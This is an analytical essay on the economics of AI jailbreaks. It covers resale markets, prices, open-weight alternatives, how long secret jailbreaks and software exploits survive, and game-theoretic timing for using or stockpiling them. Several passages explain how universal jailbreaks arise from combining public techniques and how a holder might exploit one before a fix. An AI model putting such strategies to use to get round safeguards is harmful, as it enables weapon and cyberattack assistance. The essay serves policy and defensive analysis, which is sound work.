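IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports findings from Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at Open Measures, a company that tracks activity across online platforms. The company found that people discover jailbreaks on the anonymous message board 4chan, develop them together on the chat service Discord, and sell them on Telegram. They also promote them on X, with links to the other platforms, although Aliapoulios called this last point more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data. IT Brew did not report how he gathered the data, so it is hard to tell how firm these divisions between platforms are.

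Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* recorded 13.6 million posts advertising AI services on Telegram in October 2026, more than twice September's total. Signal came second with 27,448. These posts cover many services besides jailbreaks, and a seller can post the same advert thousands of times, so the count is a poor measure of how much people buy.

### Why the prices are low

The jailbreaks in this trade mostly lack the scarcity, long life, exclusivity and wealthy customers that make the best exploits expensive.

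Ordinary jailbreaks are plentiful. Cisco's security research group, Talos, studied how attackers used AI and saw no sophisticated methods of getting past safeguards. Simple ones usually worked. The timings Davies reported suggest that jailbreaks for the most closely guarded requests are scarcer. ZeroFox found no jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 offered on Telegram in the week after their release.

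Buyers can't count on a jailbreak lasting either. Claremont Graduate University attributes the low success rates of resold prompts to developers blocking them. A subscription partly solves this problem, because the seller has to replace a jailbreak that stops working, much as Toropov did with his exploits. Trim's case suggests that some jailbreaks last longer. If the June tool used the methods from the March tutorial, they still worked after three months in public, but the evidence for that comes mainly from Trim's own adverts.

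Jailbreaks are rarely sold exclusively to one buyer. Kriminal's operators sell the same jailbreak to every subscriber and don't keep it secret from them. ThreatDown's researchers obtained the full prompt by asking the chatbot for its instructions, and anyone who did the same could start a rival service.

The customers also have modest budgets and needs, which do not call for a rare jailbreak of the strongest model. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) found growing curiosity about AI in more than 160 conversations on criminal forums over seven months. Sophos describes customers for resold keys who have limited resources and want practical access. According to Rapid7, most FraudGPT buyers use it to produce scams faster and do not need it for complex malware.

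None of the offers described above came from a broker or government contractor that wanted exclusive rights to a jailbreak. This is weak evidence that nobody makes such deals. Hacking Team's purchases became public only through a leak, and Williams's sales only through a prosecution. Firms that find customers through introductions also have no reason to advertise on Telegram.

A private sale of a jailbreak could leave even less evidence. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens found jailbreak activity in direct messages as well as on public forums. A government contractor could also hire a skilled jailbreaker as a salaried employee. There would be no sale to discover, and the employee could repair the jailbreak when it stopped working.

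### What else the buyer could use

A buyer won't pay more for a jailbreak than the cost of getting the same result another way. The most obvious alternative is an open-weight model. SiliconANGLE reports that ThreatDown counted 6,644 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Users downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. Cisco Talos watched one attacker switch from a model with safeguards to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

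These alternatives are also cheap to run. In a tutorial, Trim suggested renting a server for $3 an hour to run GLM-5 without its restrictions. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both solved every time. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of the open-weight models.

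A second alternative is a weaker hosted model. Trim's tutorial listed several to try when Claude refused, and Kriminal's customers are content with a jailbroken Grok. Developers with strict safeguards can therefore make their own models harder to misuse without raising the price of misuse much, unless their models are clearly better than the rest.

An attacker might also use fraud to get a vetted account with fewer restrictions, either by inventing a convincing security company or by stealing a login from a real one. The attacker might then not need a jailbreak. The fraud would take time and money, and the developer could still close the account, but the attacker would not have to hide every request from a classifier.

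Finally, the buyer could pay people to do the work. A customer who could hire i-Soon to break into one email account for less than $100,000 has no reason to pay $100,000 for a jailbreak that might help, although a customer who wants to break into hundreds of accounts might have a reason to.

### How long an open-weight model takes to catch up

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag averaged three months. By May 2026, its estimate for models released since January was four months, or eight points on its index of general ability.

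Estimates of the lag are longer for hacking. In July 2026, AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind on its cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated six to seven months in October 2026. The real lag may be longer, since *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks could understate it by almost a factor of two.

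A simple calculation shows why the lag matters to the price. Suppose an attacker could earn J dollars a month with a jailbroken model and S dollars with the best substitute. The substitute will catch up in L months, and the developer will block the jailbreak in T months. Then the most the jailbreak is worth is

(J − S) × L or (J − S) × T, whichever is smaller.

Suppose the attacker could earn $40,000 a month with the jailbreak and $30,000 with an open-weight model. The jailbreak adds $10,000 a month, so it is worth at most $40,000 if the lag is four months and $70,000 if it is seven. If the developer blocks it after two weeks, it is worth about $5,000, however long the lag.

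These earnings are invented, and the calculation overstates the jailbreak's value because it ignores the cost of using it and assumes that the attacker keeps the full advantage until the substitute catches up. In practice the advantage usually shrinks gradually. Epoch's scores for GPT-5 show how this can happen. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, and it scored 150.0.

| Date | Leading open-weight model | Its score | GPT-5's advantage |
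|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 145.8 | 4.2 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 3.5 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | none |

On this measure, a jailbreak of GPT-5 gave an attacker nothing extra after about eight months. That is twice the average lag, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model. The scores are also uncertain by several points, and they measure general ability, not the ability to do harm.

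OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in the same month as Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4. A jailbreak that worked on both of OpenAI's models would again have been worth having, with an advantage of almost eight points. A buyer should therefore pay much more for a jailbreak that is likely to work on the next model too than for one that works only on the current model.

### When only one model can do the job

The ceiling is low only if the substitute is nearly as good. If only one guarded model can do what the attacker wants, S is zero, and the jailbreak in the example above would be worth up to $160,000 over four months instead of $40,000. A state that wanted to disable a power grid or spy on another government might value the result at far more.

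A small difference in ability can matter a lot when a job has many steps. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. An attacker who needed control of the whole network would gain little from completing a third of the steps.

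The average lag can also hide a sudden jump in ability. AISI saw some of its largest ever increases in cyber ability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its estimated lag of four to seven months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those increases. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

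yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a similar example for general ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, which matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. By then, however, Fable 5 had scored 60. The short lag tells an attacker how quickly open-weight models reached 51, but not how long they will take to reach 60.

A jailbreak for a model like Fable 5 might sell for a high price, because a government could compare that price with the cost of the exploits the model might produce. If a jailbroken Fable 5 could find an iPhone exploit worth more than $1 million, several hundred thousand dollars for the jailbreak might be a bargain. But the government would have to look for the exploit on servers that Anthropic can monitor, and it could lose both the jailbreak and the exploit if someone reviewed its requests.

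## How long a secret attack keeps working

Buyers spread their payments over several months because nobody knows in advance how long an exploit will last. The best evidence comes from a 2017 RAND study, for which Ablon and Andy Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The records came from a private group they identify only as BUSBY. They believe its collection is fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold.

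### What became of 207 exploits

By March 2016, outsiders had exposed the flaws behind 75 of the exploits, while 79 were still secret.

| What had happened to the flaw | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Still secret, in software the vendor maintained | 66 |
| Still secret, in software the vendor had abandoned | 13 |
| An outsider found it, and a security notice or patch followed | 69 |
| An outsider discussed it publicly, without a security notice | 6 |
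| The group disclosed it | 8 |
| The vendor removed it by accident while revising the code | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

The records omit another 20 to 30 recent exploits because of the sensitivity of current operations.

To measure lifetimes, Ablon and Bogart used 127 exploits whose flaws outsiders had either exposed or not yet found. A lifetime begins when the group finds the flaw and ends when someone else makes it public. About half of the exploits were still alive when the study ended. Averaging only the completed lifetimes would leave out many of the longest ones, so they used a method from medical research that counts each exploit for as long as they could follow it.

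A quarter of the exploits died within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 years and three-quarters within 9.53 years. The estimated mean lifespan was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. That interval describes uncertainty about the average, although the study's summary presents it as the likely lifespan of any given exploit. Individual exploits vary far more. If the risk of death is constant over time, fewer than one in five would die between 5.4 and 8.8 years.

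These figures exclude exploits that stopped working because a vendor accidentally removed the flaw. In BUSBY's records, accidents account for 21 losses and outside discovery for 75, although exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that they lose most of their exploits to accidental changes. Since a holder loses exploits in both ways, the average useful life must be somewhat shorter than 6.9 years.

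None of the developers thought a customer's use of an exploit had exposed it. But customers rarely tell developers when or how they use an exploit, so the developers may not be able to know.

The study found nothing that reliably predicted whether an exploit would last. The type of flaw, the platform and whether the source code was public made no statistically significant difference to its lifespan, although the sample was too small to rule out real effects. Nine exploits relied on flaws that the group had bought from outsiders. Seven of them were exposed by outsiders or patched by the vendor, after less than a year and a half on average.

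The group took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a flaw. It finished 71% of them within a month, and the slowest took 955 days. These times exclude finding the flaw, which usually takes longer. A few weeks of development often produced an exploit that stayed secret for years. One team said it preferred its exploits to stop working after 18 months so that it could sell replacements, and that customers were content with 12 months.

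### Survival with a constant risk

The 6.9-year mean depends on an assumption. Since many exploits were still alive at the end, Ablon and Bogart could not calculate a mean directly. They fitted a curve that assumes a constant risk of death, so that an exploit that has survived for eight years is as likely to die in the next year as a new one. With a mean of 6.9 years, the share still alive after *t* years is

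e^(−t / 6.9)

This share falls to one half after 6.9 × ln 2 ≈ 4.8 years. The same calculation gives the times by which a quarter and three-quarters of the exploits have died.

| Share dead | Observed | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 50% | 5.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 75% | 9.5 years | 9.6 years |

The curve fits well except for early deaths. It predicts that about 20% of exploits die within 1.51 years, but 25% did. The close fit elsewhere is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mean was estimated by fitting this curve to the same data. The last row is also uncertain, because few exploits had been around for nine years.

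Some exploits may have failed early because the flaws they used were easier to find than others in the collection. Outsiders would find those flaws first, leaving the harder ones. In that case, an exploit that has already lasted two years would probably have more working time left than a new one.

If the risk is constant, a mean life of 6.9 years implies that about 13.5% of exploits die each year. But the study's best-known figure, a collision rate of 5.76% a year, would imply a mean life of about 17 years if it held steady.

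The two figures differ partly because they are different kinds of average. For the collision rate, Ablon and Bogart assumed that a holder discards dead exploits at the end of each year, then calculated the share that died each year and took the median. The standard deviation of those shares was 6.79 percentage points, more than the median itself, so a few bad years could raise the mean without changing the median much. The collision calculation also seems to include exploits with uncertain histories and some whose flaws the vendor had removed by accident, which lowers the rate further.

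The choice of period can also make rediscovery seem rare or common. The median collision rate was 0.87% with a check every 90 days and zero with a check every 30 days, because in most months no exploit died. Over the whole 14 years, the rate was about 40%. The 5.76% figure describes a typical year, but a holder budgeting for replacements needs the average loss, which the survival curve suggests is about 13 of every 100 exploits a year.

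### Why another study found more rediscovery

Rediscovery seems much more common among people who report flaws to vendors. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that a second party had independently reported 12.7% of them.

| Software | Flaws examined | Found again | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
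| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

These are revised figures. The first version of the paper gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted some duplicate reports that came from the same person or from Google's automated testing system. The authors then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and kept only those reported by two different parties. A flaw found by both Google's testing system and an outsider still counts as a duplicate.

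The gap between the studies is largest over short periods. Within three months, other people had also reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws. RAND's median for 90 days was less than 1%.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the two samples were collected. Herr and colleagues' data include only flaws that someone has found and reported, so flaws that are easy to find are overrepresented. Suppose a program contains 100 easy flaws, each with a 50% chance of discovery this year, and 900 hard ones, each with a 2% chance. People would report about 50 easy flaws and 18 hard ones. Easy flaws would make up 10% of the flaws but almost three-quarters of the reports. A second person is also more likely to find an easy flaw, which raises the rediscovery rate.

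BUSBY's sample contains only flaws that a skilled group turned into working exploits, whereas some of the flaws in Herr and colleagues' study may not be exploitable. Herr and colleagues also count a match when any two parties report the same flaw, while RAND counts only matches between one private group and the public. People who report flaws often use similar tools and search the same software for flaws to earn rewards.

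Figures from the bug bounty company Bugcrowd also suggest that the most valuable flaws are harder to find. According to Herr and colleagues, 16.9% of Bugcrowd's most severe flaws had duplicate reports, compared with 28.1% of those in the next most severe category.

But even the higher estimates may be too low. People have little reason to report a flaw after the vendor has patched it, so the count effectively stops then. For some open-source projects, that may be only seven days after the first report. Records can also be incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

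The early cut-off also makes it hard to say when rediscovery happens. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, but patches prevented the researchers from seeing many later ones. The figure is therefore not evidence that an exploit is fairly safe from rediscovery after its first month.

RAND's sample is probably the better guide to a government's stockpile, but it is still only one group's collection, and Herr and colleagues object that nobody else can check the data. They cite a little evidence from an actual government stockpile, a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. One of five serious flaws in the leak (20%) had already been found and patched, although they warn that nobody knows how much of the agency's collection leaked.

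Neither study measures how often two intelligence agencies find the same flaw. Their finds might overlap more than those of BUSBY and the public, because agencies want similar exploits and use similar methods, or less, because an agency that already has a few exploits for a target has little reason to look for more.

### Whether AI has shortened these lives

Both studies predate the recent surge in AI bug-finding. Business Standard (2026) reported that the US National Vulnerability Database had recorded 45,207 flaws by late July 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025, itself a record year. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier. Microsoft disclosed 642 in July, nearly five times as many as in July 2025. Google fixed 433 in one Chrome update, up from 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, and attributed the increase to better AI models and more investment.

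If doubling the number of discoveries doubled the risk to every secret exploit, the mean life in RAND's model would fall from 6.9 years to about 3.5, and the half-life from 4.8 years to 2.4. But the extra discoveries may not include the flaws that stockpilers hold. If AI mostly finds easy flaws, the difficult ones might last as long as before. The effect could also vary between products. Google found 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws itself, so anyone holding Chrome exploits has more reason to worry than someone holding exploits for software that nobody searches as carefully.

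We can't work out how long a secret attack keeps working from the number of flaws discovered, because that number doesn't show who else knew about them. Google's 433 fixes might have disabled several intelligence agencies' best exploits, or they might not have affected any.

Records of attacks don't settle the question either, because an exploit that someone is keeping for later would not appear in them. Business Standard found no rise in 2026 in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro took this as evidence against the "doom and gloom prophets". It is reasonable evidence that the surge in discoveries had not yet led to a surge in detected attacks.

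Stockpilers can also use AI to find replacements, so their stockpiles might stay the same size even if individual exploits stop working sooner. A group like BUSBY could measure the change by comparing its private list with the patches released in 2026, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

### Four ways to lose a jailbreak

An undisclosed jailbreak can stop working because someone reports it, or because the developer notices someone using it, strengthens its safeguards generally, or replaces the model. Zero-day exploits can stop working for similar reasons, though probably in different proportions.

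Reporting a jailbreak is much like rediscovering a software flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but companies don't always respond. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and even his organisation finds that developers decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. A jailbreak may therefore keep working for some time after someone reports it.

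If a developer responds to a report by blocking a whole class of jailbreaks, the fix can also stop jailbreaks in that class that only an attacker knows about. Software has a rough equivalent. The flaws that BUSBY found in 2010 fared worse than those from any other year, possibly because vendors introduced new protections in 2011 that defeated older techniques.

Using a secret jailbreak on a hosted model is probably more likely to lead to its being found and fixed than using a zero-day exploit is, though how much more likely depends on how well the developer reviews the requests it receives.

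Replacement is also a greater threat to jailbreaks than to exploits. Thirteen of BUSBY's exploits targeted software that its vendor had abandoned, and they could keep working as long as somebody ran it. When a developer withdraws a hosted model, nobody can run it, so any jailbreak that works only on that model becomes useless.

The risks from these four causes add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a jailbreak in regular use faces the following monthly risks:

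- 0.05 from reports
- 0.10 from stronger safeguards
- 0.15 from notice of its use
- 0.10 from replacement of the model

The risks total 0.40 a month. If they are constant and independent, the jailbreak lasts an average of 1 ÷ 0.40, or 2.5 months, and its half-life is 1.7 months. A holder who stops using the jailbreak removes only the risk from use, which lowers the total to 0.25 and raises the half-life to 2.8 months. A jailbreak saved for later may therefore stop working before it is needed.

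In practice, the risk of failure changes over time, and jailbreaks can fail together. A developer can disable many at once by strengthening its safeguards. Ablon and Bogart suggest that a holder of exploits may need only a few backups for each target. Their survival curve supports this. If three exploits each have a 13.5% chance of failing in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three that year is about 1 in 400. But three jailbreaks that rely on the same weakness could all fail in one update. Backups help only if they rely on different weaknesses, and the holder may not know whether they do.

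### How quickly experts can find another

The time it takes to replace a jailbreak matters as much as how long it lasts. The AISI times that Davies reported, including the rise from ten minutes to over seven hours between two models, come from experts who had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading developers. The times also differed between developers. In his talk, published in December 2025, Davies said that some of the latest models took the team about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

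Seven hours is far less than the 22 days BUSBY typically needed to build an exploit, and those 22 days don't include the time spent finding the flaw. Losing a jailbreak would have been only an inconvenience for a team as skilled as AISI's. An ordinary criminal might take far longer or fail, and so would have more reason to protect a working jailbreak or buy one.

The time needed to find a jailbreak may have kept increasing with newer models, but it's hard to know without more recent figures. Universal jailbreaks still existed in August 2026, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that someone had found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that produced help with cyberattacks. They did not say how long it took to find.

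Davies expected attackers to keep up. Each time defenders had made progress, his team had developed more sophisticated attacks. If that continues, jailbreaks may become more like exploits, which take a lot of work to develop and are hard to replace.

### How many exist, and whether they carry over

A model may have many universal jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found "tens to hundreds" in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public. A stockpiler therefore can't expect to have the only one for a model, although theirs may still be the only one the developer hasn't seen.

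There is less evidence on whether jailbreaks carry over from one model to the next. AISI's team broke the earlier model in ten minutes using a public attack they already knew about. The later model took far longer, so public attacks were presumably no longer enough. This is consistent with jailbreaks carrying over until a developer makes a serious effort to stop them, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

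A second finding from Davies supports the same interpretation. His team found that models with higher scores on a test of scientific knowledge were slightly more robust in a public jailbreaking competition, but the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes most of the improvement to deliberate investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers and additional training. A jailbreak might therefore keep working on a more capable model with similar safeguards, but stop working on the original model if the developer adds a new classifier.

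This matters to a stockpiler waiting for a more powerful model. The jailbreak has to survive any safeguards the developer adds before the release, and a developer that expects its new model to be more dangerous is likely to add some.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how often jailbreaks work on models from several companies. More people could find and report such a jailbreak, but a report to one company may not reach the others. The confidentiality terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes make it unclear whether a finder may warn the other affected companies.

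### When two jailbreaks are the same

A collision rate measures how often two people find the same thing. With software flaws, a match is usually clear because both reports lead to the same mistake in the code and one patch fixes it. Even so, someone has to decide whether two reports match. When Herr and colleagues checked one Chrome flaw, they found two later reports that the database had marked as duplicates. They counted neither, because one turned out to concern different software and nobody could reproduce the other.

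A jailbreak can't be identified by a faulty line of code. Two people might use the same idea in different words, or combine the same techniques in a different order. Whether they have found the same jailbreak depends on the purpose of the comparison.

Suppose there are ten techniques, and any two combine to make a working jailbreak. This gives 45 possible jailbreaks. If you hold one and a stranger finds one at random, the chance that they are identical is 1 in 45, or about 2%. The chance that they share at least one technique is 17 in 45, or about 38%. Either figure could serve as a collision rate.

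The stockpiler cares whether the stranger's report will lead to a fix that also stops their own jailbreak. If the developer blocks only the reported wording, collisions are rare because almost every jailbreak is worded differently. If it can block both techniques wherever they occur, 38% is the better estimate. A classifier that recognises something common to all ten techniques would stop all 45 pairs after a single report. The effective collision rate therefore depends on how broadly the developer repairs its safeguards, and it can rise even if nobody finds more jailbreaks.

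The same problem affects estimates of how many jailbreaks exist. Ten techniques produce 45 jailbreaks when combined in pairs and 120 when combined in threes, so the "tens to hundreds" that researchers found might come from a small number of weaknesses. If so, a developer could remove many of the jailbreaks with a few good fixes.

### The missing half-life

No one appears to have published a measured half-life for undisclosed jailbreaks. Developers release new flagship models within months of each other, so jailbreaks that work on only one model probably have a shorter half-life than the five years of BUSBY's exploits. This is an inference from how often models change, and jailbreaks that also work on later models could last much longer.

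The reporting body that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would publish how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks. These figures would measure how long jailbreaks survive after someone reports them, but not how long undisclosed ones last. AISI's team reports the jailbreaks it finds to developers and helps to fix them, so the lifetimes of those jailbreaks would be little help in estimating how long an attacker's secret ones keep working.

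To repeat RAND's study for jailbreaks, someone would have to keep a collection of them secret, test each one at regular intervals and record when it stopped working. BUSBY could test its exploits in private, but tests on a hosted model run on the provider's servers, so they could expose some of the jailbreaks and lead the provider to block them.

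## When a holder uses a secret attack and when it waits

Someone who holds a secret attack can use it today or save it for something better. Using it may expose it and make it useless, but saving it gives others time to find the same flaw and the developer time to strengthen its defences. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when a state should use a stored exploit. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* (2026) applies similar reasoning to jailbreaks, except that the holder is waiting for a more capable AI model rather than an important enough event.

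### What a job must be worth

Axelrod and Iliev divide time into periods, such as years. Each year brings one opportunity to use the exploit, and they call its worth the stakes. The holder knows this year's stakes but only the odds of what later years will bring. The calculation needs four other quantities:

- stealth (S), the chance that the exploit will still work next year if the holder uses it now
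- persistence (P), the chance that it will still work next year if the holder doesn't use it
- the discount factor (w), which is 0.9 if a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today
- the value of the exploit (V), meaning what a working exploit is worth before the holder learns the year's stakes

Stealth is usually lower than persistence, because using an exploit gives someone a chance to notice it.

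If the holder uses the exploit on a job worth s, it gains s at once and has a chance S of keeping a working exploit. That is worth s + wSV in total. Waiting is worth wPV. Using the exploit is therefore better when

s > w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the hidden loss from using the exploit. Using it raises the chance of losing it by P − S, and an exploit that still works next year is worth wV today.

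V itself depends on how well the holder chooses its jobs, so the threshold and the value have to be worked out together. Suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the holder acts only when they exceed a threshold T. It then acts in a share 1 − T of years and gains (1 + T)/2 on average when it does, so

V = (1 − T) × [(1 + T)/2 + wSV] + T × wPV

At the best threshold, T equals w(P − S)V. With w and P both at 0.9, the two equations give these results:

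| Stealth | Best threshold | Value of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

If using an exploit adds no risk of losing it, the holder should take every job. Even an exploit with a one-in-ten chance of surviving its first use is worth using on an average job. Waiting a year also reduces its expected value by 19%.

We can replace these invented figures with rough measurements. Axelrod and Iliev suggest estimating stealth from research by Bilge and Dumitras, in which zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average. If the risk of detection is constant, 31% of such attacks would last a year. RAND's mean exploit life of 6.9 years gives a persistence of 0.87. The threshold is then about 0.40, so a state with such an exploit should use it on the best 60% of jobs. The true threshold may be lower, because the 312-day average includes only attacks that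 somebody eventually noticed.

A jailbreak with a short life has a lower threshold. The illustrative jailbreak described earlier has a monthly risk of 0.25 if its holder leaves it alone and 0.40 if the holder uses it, so its monthly persistence is 0.78 and its monthly stealth is 0.67. With the same yearly discount, the threshold is about 0.16, so the holder should use it on five jobs out of six.

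When the holder should attack also depends on how widely the stakes vary. Axelrod and Iliev give an example in which a die decides the year's stakes, from 1 to 6. If persistence is 0.9 and stealth is 0.45, the holder should act on a roll of 3 or more. They then change the stakes to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, because they think the most important events in international affairs are far more important than typical ones. With the same persistence and stealth, the holder should wait for a 5 or a 6.

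A criminal who sells stolen card numbers earns about the same this month as next month, so Axelrod and Iliev conclude that the criminal should use an exploit as soon as possible and for as long as it works. Waiting would only delay the same job and make the exploit less likely to work.

*CyGym* (2025), a framework for simulating attacks and defences on a computer network, assumes that the defender learns of a zero-day as soon as the attacker uses it. This simplifies the calculation, but it would make the simulated attackers too cautious if real defenders often miss early attacks.

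### Four cases

Axelrod and Iliev compare their model with four historical cases. One is Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. They judge that its persistence was low because it relied on four zero-days. Its stealth was good, since it avoided detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high because delaying Iran's programme was worth most before Iran could build a weapon. All three considerations favoured early use. RAND's figures roughly support their judgement that persistence was low. If Stuxnet needed all four zero-days and each had a 13.5% chance of failing in a year, the chance that all would survive the year was 56%.

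Their second case is an Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which spread to 30,000 workstations. The attack had little stealth, and the company finished cleaning up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev think Iran acted quickly because the stakes were high, since it presumably wanted to show that it would respond to Stuxnet.

The remaining cases fit less well. China's army carried out years of industrial espionage even though the stakes were not especially high and vigilant targets often detected it. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected its tools to become obsolete soon, or expected careless targets not to notice them.

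In the last case, China cut off exports of rare-earth minerals in September 2010 while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Japan released him within three days, but it and other countries then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have saved it for a more important dispute.

These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because almost any behaviour fits if the analyst can either choose values to justify it or call it a mistake. For the espionage, Axelrod and Iliev started with what China did and looked for values of S and P that would justify it. For the minerals, they kept their values of S and P and concluded that China had made a mistake.

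They also predicted that a growing market would encourage more people to look for flaws, which would lower the persistence of each exploit. Holders would then use exploits sooner, and prices would fall. When they wrote, the most valuable exploits were selling for over $100,000, and brokers now advertise prices in the millions. The price prediction has therefore failed at the top of the market, perhaps because the best-defended targets became harder to attack.

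### The rush before the Exchange patch

The attacks on Microsoft Exchange in early 2021 are a better test, because the exploit's persistence changed suddenly on known dates. Exchange is email software that many organisations run on their own servers. DEVCORE, a Taiwanese security firm, combined two Exchange flaws into a working exploit on 31 December 2020, according to TechTarget, and reported them to Microsoft on 5 January.

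Other people already had the Exchange exploit. Volexity, an American security firm, traced attacks back to 3 January, and DomainTools' *Examining Exchange Exploitation and its Lessons for Defenders* (2021) mentions signs that the attacks may have begun in November. For weeks the attackers were careful. Volexity researcher Adair said in Dark Reading's *More Details Emerge on the Microsoft Exchange Server Attacks* that most of what the firm saw was "low and slow", often the subtle theft of email.

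The timeline published by KrebsOnSecurity (2021) shows how quickly this changed:

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February | Microsoft confirms to DEVCORE that it plans to release the patch on 9 March |
| 26–27 February | Targeted attacks turn into a worldwide scan, and attackers rapidly install backdoors |
| 2 March | Microsoft releases the patch a week early |
| 5 March | At least 30,000 American organisations have backdoors on their servers |

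Under Axelrod and Iliev's rule, we would expect a rush like this. Once a patch is about to arrive, the exploit will soon be worth much less whether or not anyone uses it. Persistence falls towards stealth, so P − S and the threshold both shrink towards zero. Servers that were not worth the risk in January become worth attacking. Ryan Kalember of the security firm Proofpoint told The Japan Times (2021) that the attackers behaved almost as though they knew their window was about to close.

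Microsoft's *Analyzing attacks taking advantage of the Exchange Server vulnerabilities* (2021) reported that many of the compromised servers had not yet suffered ransomware or data theft, so attackers may have been keeping their access for later. Patching a server does not necessarily remove an attacker who is already inside, and passwords stolen from it may still work. The attackers had used an exploit that would soon stop working to gain access that could last much longer.

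A leak could also explain the timing. On 23 February, Microsoft sent test code for the flaws to about 80 security partners. Help Net Security's *As attacks on Exchange servers escalate, Microsoft investigates potential PoC exploit leak* described an inquiry into whether one of them had leaked it, since some tools in the second wave of attacks resembled the test code. The security firm ESET saw five more spying groups using the flaws from 28 February, and a leak would account for that number of newcomers. In ESET's *Exchange servers under siege from at least 10 APT groups* (2021), researcher Matthieu Faou pointed out that groups with the exploit before the patch could not have built it by studying the patch.

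Both explanations may be right. The approaching patch gives a reason to hurry, and a leak would explain how so many groups were able to attack. The model predicts that attackers wait and then rush, which is what happened if the careful attackers of January were also the noisy attackers of late February. If the noisy attackers were newcomers, they had never waited. DomainTools concluded that nobody could precisely identify the groups that used the flaws first, so it remains unclear which happened.

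The newcomers would in any case have given the original attackers less reason to hold back, because one group's restraint does little to keep an exploit secret when several groups have it. According to Adair, the noisy attacks also led Microsoft to release the patch earlier than planned, which left every group less time to use the exploit before it was patched.

A holder of a jailbreak might get no such warning, because the developer of a hosted model can update a classifier without announcing a date. But if several developers had to coordinate a fix for a jailbreak that affected them all, a leak could start a similar rush. The holder could ask the model for as much useful material as possible while the jailbreak still worked. Any new zero-days the model produced would remain useful after developers blocked the jailbreak.

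### Waiting for a more capable model

The essay on jailbreaks considers an attacker who can use a jailbreak now or save it for a later model. It makes two assumptions. The jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so the chance that it still works after a delay of Δ months is

2^(−Δ/h)

The second assumption is that a working jailbreak becomes more valuable as AI improves. If using it today is worth one unit, using it after Δ months is worth

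1 + Δ/τ

where τ is the number of months in which AI ability doubles. Each doubling adds one unit, so a jailbreak that earns $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting is the product of the two expressions.

The best delay follows from comparing two rates. The jailbreak's monthly risk of failing is (ln 2)/h. The monthly growth in its value, as a share of what it is already worth, is 1/(τ + Δ). This share falls as the delay gets longer, because each month adds the same amount to a larger total. The attacker should wait until growth no longer exceeds the risk, which gives a best delay of

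max(0, h/ln 2 − τ)

Since h/ln 2 is the jailbreak's average lifetime, waiting pays only if that lifetime is longer than the doubling time.

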